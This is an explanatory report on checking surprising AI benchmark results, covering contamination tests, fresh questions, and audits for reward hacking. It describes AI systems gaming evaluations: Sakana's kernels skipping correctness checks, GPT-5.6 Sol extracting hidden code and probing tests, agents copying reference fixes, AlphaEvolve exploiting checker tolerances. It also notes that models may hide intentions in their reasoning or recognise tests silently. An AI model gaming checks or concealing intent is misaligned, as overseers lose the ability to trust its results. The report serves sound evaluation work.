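Oren and colleagues describe a cleverer test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). Many benchmarks are files of questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that never saw the file in training has no basis for predicting that order. If it saw the file several times, it may assign the published order a slightly higher probability than any other.

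A language model assigns a probability to any text. The investigator works out the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order, then in many random orders, and compares them:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled orders)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the test examples in their published order than in any of 999 shuffled orders, the chance of that result is 1 in 1,000 for a model that has never seen the published order (p = 0.001). The investigator needs neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Oren and colleagues could detect contamination in a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and on test sets of 1,000 examples.

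The test controls false alarms unusually well, and a more capable model is no better at guessing an arbitrary order. But if the order follows a rule, such as date or difficulty, a very capable model might work out the rule and look contaminated when it is not. The test also needs probabilities from the model's developer, which many companies do not provide. It misses models that saw the questions one at a time or in a different order. A positive result shows that the model saw the file, but not how much this raised its score.

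### Whether detection survives reasoning training

Those methods date from a time when models were trained mostly on text. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs of contamination remain after reinforcement learning.

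Wang and colleagues deliberately contaminated two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model, and held back the other half. They then tested how well ten detection methods could tell the two halves apart. As in the X-ray study, they measured success with the AUC, so guessing gives 50%.

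Five of the ten methods scored within six points of guessing before any reinforcement learning. The better ones mostly relied on the model's confidence in its own answers, which tended to be higher on questions it had seen. The table gives the results for Qwen before and after reinforcement learning on clean problems. The averages for the three simpler methods are calculated from the published results.

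| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best method, LiRA | 89% | 80% |
| Average AUC of three simpler methods | 73% | 58% |
| Test score of the contaminated model | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Test score of a clean model | 38.4% | 40.5% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that contamination still inflated scores by 7.1 points after reinforcement learning, but they compared the contaminated model with a clean one that had not had this extra training. A fairer comparison, with a clean model that had also received it, gives about 5 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama. Llama therefore kept most of its advantage and Qwen somewhat more than half, while the simpler detection methods lost most of their power. More reinforcement learning made contamination even harder to detect. After 156 steps, far fewer than many developers use, the simpler methods were close to guessing.

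The gap in confidence between seen and unseen questions closes because reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its successful answers to every question, and confidence has more room to grow on the unseen ones. Wang and colleagues trace this to clipping, a standard technique that limits how much any one attempt can change the model. A training method that did not close the gap did so once clipping was added. Since many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, a developer could hide contamination this way without intending to.

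In a separate experiment, researchers gave finished reasoning models a final round of training on benchmark questions with step-by-step solutions. Scores rose sharply, and almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so confidence no longer distinguished the questions they had seen from those they hadn't.

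A signal that is weak for one question can still be useful over a whole benchmark. If an investigator has 500 questions that the model may have seen and 500 comparable ones that it certainly has not, an AUC of 58% is more than 4 standard errors above guessing. With 15 of each, the number in half of a 30-question mathematics contest, it is less than one standard error above. The hard part is finding 500 unseen questions that match the others in style and difficulty.

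The experiments used small models, and nobody outside the laboratories can repeat them on the largest ones. Given their results, though, if these methods find no contamination in a reasoning model, that is still poor evidence that the model had not seen the answers. The question-order test was not among the ten methods, but it also relies on the model's probabilities, so reinforcement learning may weaken it too.

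### Fresh questions of the same kind

A more robust check is to test the model on new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new primary-school arithmetic problems that imitates GSM8k, a popular older benchmark. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

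Comparing a model's scores on the original benchmark and on new questions requires only the ability to ask the model questions. It measures how many points came from exposure to the benchmark, which is what an evaluator cares about. Reinforcement learning cannot hide the gap between the scores without also improving real ability. But the new questions have to be as hard as the old ones. An evaluator can check this by testing an older model whose training ended before the original benchmark appeared. If that model also does worse on the new questions, they are harder.

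By the formula above, the gap equals (1 − a) × f, so it shrinks as honest ability rises. In the table, the system has memorised half of the old benchmark, and both tests have 500 questions.

| Score on fresh questions | Score on old questions | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 7.1 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 3.0 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.9 |

The system has memorised as many answers in the last row as in the first, but the comparison cannot show it. This matters less than it seems to, because a system that scores 99% on fresh questions can do the task whether or not it has seen the old ones.

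Fresh questions are hard to write for a superhuman system, because the tester must know the answers to questions that the best experts can't answer. This is possible for a few kinds of problem, where the tester can start from the answer. For example, it is easy to multiply two huge prime numbers and very hard to recover them from the product. For most expert work nobody knows how to do the equivalent, so testing with fresh questions is weakest where the claims are most startling.

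### Questions that appeared after training ended

Evaluators can draw some of these questions from events, discoveries or measurements that did not exist when the model's training ended, and nobody has to know the answers in advance. The strictest version is a forecast of something that has not happened yet.

*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) applied the idea to proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Tu, a researcher who writes about AI and biology, gave models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict it, and Fable 5.2 did better than every open program built for proteins that Tu tried. No model from another developer showed any sign of this ability.

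Such a result might mean that the models had memorised a public database, and Tu ran two controls that help check this. When Tu shuffled the amino acids, the predictions failed, so the models were using the order of the amino acids and not just which ones were present. Then, in November 2026, Tu added 56 proteins that had first become public that August and shared less than half of their sequence with any earlier protein. The models still predicted them. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the models on protein sequences in bulk. But no model could have memorised proteins that were not in any database when its training ended, so the skill appears to be real.

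Testing a model on questions written after its training cutoff is reliable only if the cutoff date is accurate. Developers choose which date to publish, and they may later train the model on newer material. Each release also needs new questions, because the next model may have learned the previous ones. Even a new question can closely resemble an old one, which is why Tu excluded such questions.

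### The Erdős problems

A claimed discovery is the extreme case of a fresh question, because supposedly nobody knew the answer. Checking the claim means finding out whether someone had already found it.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand open questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the results, acknowledged that the solutions were already in the literature.

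The mathematics was correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, which was to assume that a question listed as unanswered had not been answered anywhere. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding the papers, because some were obscure enough that a specialist had missed them. But skill at searching is little evidence of whether a model can prove a new theorem.

### The enzyme system

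The dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to settle because the earlier work was unpublished. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the find on 23 September and said Claude had made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is found in large viruses that infect bacteria and centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a series of repeated DNA sequences, somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

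Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report for people to review. The enzyme was not new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, with its repeats and an extra protein.

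Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that he had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. The New York Times examined his records, which seemed to show that he had used Claude extensively in his research. Rodríguez Mestre told the Turkish news agency AA that Claude could also read parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). Both groups had used the same 2022 experiment to show that the virus uses the repeats.

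The Irish Times quotes Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them. If that is accurate, it rules out the most worrying way Claude could have seen the answers. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, and Mestre says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He told CNN he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

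Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of the enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Knowledge of the system had spread beyond Mestre's group. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about it. A company that Mestre once advised filed a patent application covering the enzymes in 2023. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so text about the enzymes could have reached a model without coming from anyone's private chats, though that would matter only if the text described the repeats.

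Anthropic's strongest evidence is its record of the search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also link this to signals inside Claude Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that the agent found the pattern by looking, but something in training could still have made this enzyme seem more worth examining than thousands of others. The search was also broad enough to find the system without a hint, so the overlap with Mestre's work is less of a coincidence than it sounds.

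Mestre's group very probably knew of the system first, so it was probably not novel. Claude may still have found it independently, as rival laboratories often make the same discovery separately.

A probe like OpenAI's could test this further. Mestre's drafts contain arbitrary details that nobody could work out from the DNA, such as his group's nickname for the system, "jumbotrons". Newspapers have since printed the nickname, but the model that ran the search finished training before then, so an investigator could still test it. If it connected the name with these enzymes, it would almost certainly have learned it from text about the group's work. If it did not, the experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest that this would be only weak evidence that it hadn't seen such text. An outside auditor could check more decisively by searching Anthropic's training data for Mestre's drafts.

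## Checking whether the system exploited the scoring

A system that has never seen the answers may still have exploited the scoring. To find out, an evaluator usually has to inspect the finished work or read a record of how the system produced it.

### Sakana AI's withdrawn speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models.

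Outsiders who analysed the kernels could not verify the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In some cases, the flaw let a kernel skip the correctness check, so it could run very fast without producing correct output. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted this, apologised and promised to revise its results.

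Before the announcement, Sakana had already thrown out some results because the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. This was a warning, because a system that has exploited a test once may well have done so again without anyone noticing.

Sakana's researchers later measured how much such loopholes matter. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used Stanford benchmark. The kernels averaged 3.13 times the speed of PyTorch, but only 1.49 times once the researchers excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the cheating kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

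The hardware sets an honest ceiling on speed, which gives evaluators a quick check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example on Nvidia's H100 chip. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion calculations (2 × 4,096³), and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second:

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

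A kernel that finishes in less than the minimum time the work requires cannot be doing all of it. If PyTorch took 3 milliseconds, for example, any claimed speed-up above about 22 times would be impossible. But a kernel that skips part of the work, with a claimed speed-up of 10 times, would pass this check, so someone would still have to read the code.

### How a run can pass without doing the task

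An automatic test checks for a few signs that the work is done, such as matching outputs or a short running time. A system can sometimes produce those signs without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in the test environment, interfering with the test, or fitting its output to the few cases tested.

KernelBench reports several ways that submissions exploited the scoring. Some called existing library code instead of a new kernel. Others computed nothing, but passed because the checker read memory that already held the correct answer. Others disrupted the timing, so that slow work looked fast. KernelBench warns that new exploits appear after the known ones are fixed, and are often harder to detect.

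Some cases are less clear. One KernelBench task asked for the average of a list of numbers that always add up to 1. That average depends only on the list's length, so a program can return a constant and always be right. A programmer might call this a clever optimisation, but it doesn't show whether the system can write a fast kernel.

When judging whether a score is valid, NIST, the US government's standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule and had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong. Whether a model knowingly ignores instructions is a separate question, and it matters more to people deciding whether to trust the model with real work.

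### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks, one of the most closely watched measures of AI ability. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, enough to make the measure almost unusable. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

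The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the fastest doubling time in METR's data, 89 days, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year.

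The choice can make a large difference to the score. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system could not have done any of the four tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have done them all. Excluding the runs assumes that those tasks were no harder than the others, which is unlikely if the system cheats when it gets stuck. For Sol, excluding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a capable model, which is why that interval is so wide.

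METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. METR therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research.

The benchmark scores are decent evidence for this even if cheating inflated some of them, because inflation would make Sol look further ahead than it was. The trend is weaker evidence. Seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, the three doubling times in METR's data predict a horizon of about 11, 16 or 27 hours. Sol's 11.3 hours fits the lowest prediction, and 71 hours is well above the highest. But Sol could have really broken from the trend, and METR needed the measurement to detect that.

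METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How a transcript audit works

METR could separate the three figures only because it had checked the runs for cheating. The most direct check for reward hacking is a transcript audit, which means reading the recorded steps of a run to see how the system reached its result. AI judges now do most of this reading because there are too many long runs for people to review.

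Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro, has published one of the largest audits. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Each run received one of three labels:

- **Legitimate**: the solution reflects the ability that the task was meant to test. This is the default.
- **Unearned**: the run passed without meeting the task's requirements, but there is too little evidence of deliberate exploitation.
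- **Unearned violation**: the record shows a specific way around the evaluation, that the agent knowingly chose it, and that it affected the grade or was meant to.

In one violation, the agent downloaded the original version of the file it had been asked to write and copied it. In another, the task had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent adjusted an arbitrary number in its calculation until the result began with them. By contrast, an agent that claimed to have verified a fact on a web page that did not contain it received only the "unearned" label, because nothing showed that it made the false claim to influence the grading.

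The audit starts with ordinary software that scans each run for warning signs such as searches of a project's history, connections to outside websites and contact with grading files. An AI judge then reads the run, the submitted work and the test results, and assigns a label. If it calls the run legitimate, a second AI judge looks for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If it calls the run unearned, the second judge sees the reasons and tests whether the evidence supports them. When the two disagree, a different model decides. This procedure changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

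### How far to trust the judges

To validate the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 of them, or 87.2%. But their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

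If two people both use the same label for nearly every item, they will often agree even if they assign their labels at random. Here chance agreement was about 83%, so kappa is (0.872 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17, or about 0.25.

Only one breakdown of the two researchers' judgments fits the published figures. They agreed that 33 runs were unearned and one was legitimate. The stricter researcher called the remaining five unearned, and the other called them legitimate.

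The AI judges matched the two researchers on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed on the exact label. Only one of those runs was legitimate, so the check provides almost no information about how often the judges wrongly flag legitimate runs. The other 30 were unearned, and labeling all of them correctly is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% on such runs. These 31 runs were also the ones that people found easiest to classify.

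### Violations on SWE-Bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that the older models had all passed. The newest model's row covers only those tasks that it also passed. Results for SWE-Bench Pro varied widely.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15% to 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60% to 84% |
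| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59% to 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

Most of the violations involved the reference solution, which agents could often find in the project's history.

Luo and colleagues warn against reading these rates as traits of the models. They did not give every model the same access to the internet or to project histories, which may explain part of the fall in the newest models, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the others had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. If its attempts were independent and all passed, its 24% rate corresponds to only about 9% per attempt, so the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may have been steeper than it looks.

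Selection also affects the comparison, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and failed tasks aren't counted. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73% to 11%.

The raw scores misleadingly rank Fable 5 above Fable 5.1 and Sol above Astra. Both rankings reverse when passes with violations are excluded. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks, but only 13 of those passes were free of violations, while Fable 5.1 passed 36, 32 of them without violations. Sol passed all 104 of its tasks, but only 33 without violations, while Astra passed 96, all without violations.

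The violation rate can also understate how unreliable a score is. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on 2% of its tasks, but the judges labelled another 28% unearned. The violation rate is the right figure for judging whether a model cheats, but an evaluator deciding how much of the score to believe should use the total, about 30%.

### What happens when the answers are sealed off

A system that passed by exploiting a loophole may still have been able to do the task. To find out, an evaluator has to close the loophole and run the test again, as Cursor did with SWE-Bench Pro.

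Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and the full run but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

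When Cursor ran the model in a stricter harness that removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, the model's score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. The different ways of counting cheating can be compared with the result of this cleaner test.

| How retrieved fixes count | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 87.1% |
| As failures | about 32% |
| Not at all | about 71% |
| Cursor reruns the test with the answers sealed off | 73.0% |

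The second and third rows, calculated from Cursor's figures, imply that the model could have fixed on its own about three quarters of the bugs whose solutions it had looked up. Counting each retrieved fix as a failure would therefore have understated its ability far more than counting each as a success overstated it. Leaving those runs out happened to give nearly the right answer, but there is no reason to expect this on other tests. For Sol, leaving them out gave the least certain figure of all.

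Leaked answers also widened the gap between two models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages. Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness, with both at maximum effort. In the stricter harness, the lead was 6.0 points. If the stricter harness removed nothing else that affected scores, more than half of the apparent improvement came from the newer model's greater use of leaked answers.

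A model can sometimes infer from the test environment that an answer exists. In one task, Opus could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because the software installed for the test was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Instructions can also encourage reward hacking. Jain reports more attempts when Cursor told models to keep working without stopping.

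### Rates that change from test to test

The same model can cheat often on one test and rarely on another. Luo and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a set of mainly software tasks. They suggest this may be partly because models could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. In their own audit, Fable 5 had a violation on 73% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 1.5% in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

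A third example is *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software projects. An AI judge rated 1,300 runs for suspicious behaviour. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear one. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 submitted exploits, so none earned a passing score.

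That perfect record is partly a result of the method. The audit finds only exploits that leave traces in the run or trigger the benchmark's own alarms. An exploit that did neither would not be counted among the 132 or as a failure of the defences, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

These differences make a general cheating rate for AI systems nearly useless as a prior for judging a startling score with Bayes' rule. The prior needs to come from the same model, on the same test, with the same harness and instructions. If nobody has audited such runs, even a small audit is worth doing. Finding no violations in 20 randomly chosen passes would nearly rule out a rate of 73% but leave rates up to about 14% plausible.

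### What audits miss

Audits work best when the exploit involves an action. A system that downloads an answer leaves a command in the record even if it never explains why. An auditor can recognise this without being able to solve the task, so audits can still work on a superhuman system. But a system that fits its work to the visible tests, or guesses what the benchmark rewards, may leave no such trace.

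Intent is harder to establish because the evidence for it is often the system's written reasoning. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, and it praised OpenAI for not training the model against what it writes there. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A model that stopped writing down its plans would get fewer "violation" labels and more "unearned" ones without behaving any better.

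Written reasoning may also be incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested. The reasoning alone doesn't show whether Sol recognised tests less often or recognised them without mentioning it.

AI judges also make mistakes, and the share of their flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the passes that involved cheating and 5% of the honest ones. If half of all passes involved cheating, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only 1% did, about 15% of the flags are correct, so people need to review the flagged runs before accusing a model of cheating.

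Missed violations matter most when the measured rate is near zero. If Scale AI's judges missed half of the violations, roughly as AI monitors did on the complex impossible tasks, Astra's result of 0 in 96 would be compatible with a true rate of up to almost 8%, rather than 4%. Judges that check code for errors are also unreliable. Lange and colleagues tuned three AI verifiers to recognise incorrect kernels, and the verifiers were 73% to 82% accurate on sets where guessing would get half right.

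### Repairs that leave another route open

Once an audit has found an exploit, the benchmark's maintainers can repair the task. Luo and colleagues show why checking that the recorded exploit now fails is not enough to verify the repair.

Researchers blocked access to the reference solution in the history of one SWE-Bench Pro task, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the task's files, and one in seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, no later attempt reached the protected material.

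Another task asked agents to reconstruct a robot's description from its parts. Three models had downloaded the original description from three different places. Blocking any one address would have achieved little, so the researchers cut off outside internet access. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed, and the judges found it legitimate. That pass also showed that the fix had not accidentally made the task impossible.

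A few clean attempts are weak evidence that no route remains. If a system finds a leftover route once in seven attempts, eight new attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. It takes about 20 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it. A more capable model may also find a route that the models used to check the repair missed, so the maintainers need to repeat the check with each new generation.

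Another drawback of waiting for models to find exploits is that published scores may already be wrong by then. Luo and colleagues describe efforts to look for exploits in advance. An automated tool called BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks. In another project, one AI agent attacked a test, a second repaired it, and a third confirmed that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, repeating this process cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero. That result covers only the attacks the researchers tried, but the repaired test is a much better starting point than one nobody has attacked.

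## Checking the work itself instead of the score

Even a repaired benchmark may have a loophole that nobody has found. For some tasks, an evaluator can avoid this problem by ignoring the score and checking the answer directly. This can work for a superhuman system if the answer is much easier to check than to find.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

A task has verification asymmetry when its answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. A person with no better method would divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051.

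The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. If both factors have 20 digits, there may be about 2 quintillion primes to try, which would take about 70 years at a billion divisions a second. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but even those become impractical for numbers many hundreds of digits long, while checking the answer still takes a single multiplication.

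Someone who checks a factorization by multiplying the factors doesn't have to trust the system or understand how it found them. But the check only shows that the answer is right, and a system that copied the factors from a website would pass too. The answer is evidence of ability only if nobody had it beforehand.

When nobody had the answer beforehand, the evaluator no longer needs a good estimate of how often honest systems succeed. In the earlier example, half of the systems cheated and an honest one had a 5% to 90% chance of reaching the score, so the probability that a system with that score had cheated was anywhere from 36% to 91%. If the result is instead a correct answer to an unsolved problem, which a cheating system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing, that probability falls to between 0.1% and 2% over the same range for honest systems.

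Simple checks can still have flaws. A program that only multiplied the two numbers would accept 1 and 8,051 as factors of 8,051, which is a useless answer. Multiplication also cannot confirm a system's report that some other number has no factors besides 1 and itself.

### AlphaFold2 and the unsolved crystal

Each protein folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which can take years to find by experiment. For half a century, scientists tried to predict the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some successes reported in the early 1990s may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure.

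To prevent this, a group led by the biologist John Moult started CASP in 1994, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has released. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main accuracy score, GDT-TS, compares the position of one carbon atom per amino acid in the predicted and experimental structures:

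GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their correct position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a mostly random structure and 50 means the right overall shape. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

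Progress in predicting protein structures largely stalled between the CASP contests of 2002 and 2016. In 2018, the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, and the first version of AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, came top. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the best of the other entries scored below 60. According to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), about two thirds of AlphaFold2's predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences from the experimental structures are about as large as experimental errors.

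The assessors knew this entrant only as group 427. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, concluded that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team, who were also assessors, offered a way to find out. They had been trying for almost a decade to solve the structure of a receptor protein from a single-celled organism, but could not work it out from the X-ray data they had from crystals of the protein.

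When X-rays pass through a crystal, they scatter into a pattern of spots. To calculate the structure, researchers need both the brightness of each spot and the phase of the waves that made it, but they can measure only the brightness. They can sometimes estimate the phases by molecular replacement. They use a computer to place a model of a similar structure in the crystal, calculate the phases it would produce and combine these with the measured brightness. If the model is close enough to the truth, the result shows the real structure, including parts that were wrong in the model.

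The protein became target T1100. AlphaFold2's prediction scored around 80, and those of the next best groups scored around 55. Lupas's team readily solved the structure using the AlphaFold2 models. The other predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use for molecular replacement.

Leaked answers could not explain this result, because nobody had the answer, and even the laboratory's own scientists could not solve their data. Group 427 also had no influence over the X-ray measurements, so it could not have tampered with the check. Phases borrowed from a model do pull the result towards that model, which is a weakness of the method. Crystallographers guard against this by setting aside some of the measurements and testing whether the finished structure predicts them.

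Agreement between the entrants would have been a much worse check. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranked groups for this protein submitted a structure from the same public prediction server, some with small changes, so their agreement came mostly from that shared source.

A group that can solve a problem the experimenters could not has little need to cheat on easier ones. The result therefore made cheating a much less likely explanation for AlphaFold2's other scores, though one protein cannot prove that all of them were obtained honestly.

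An evaluator can use the same procedure elsewhere, given a question that nobody can answer, including the developer and the people setting the test, and a check that the developer does not control. Ideally, the evaluator chooses the question after the system is finished and decides in advance what will count as success. Lupas's team happened to have a suitable question already, but much important work has no easy check.

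### Checking programs and how AlphaEvolve exploited them

Mathematics has many questions whose answers can be checked directly. Some ask for a specific object, such as a network or a formula with certain properties, and a short program can test whether a proposed object has them. HorizonMath, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), consists of 101 problems of this kind. Epoch AI has a similar set of 50.

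A computer program that checks answers can be exploited like any other scoring code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that get higher scores from a checker. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors, describes using it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known solutions and improved several, but it was also very good at finding flaws in the verification code.

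In one case Tao has described, the task was to find a polygon where every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The checker accepted distances that matched to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the checker counted their distances as equal. If the margin is a billionth of a unit, four corners within a ten-billionth of a unit of each other will pass, even though they do not solve the problem.

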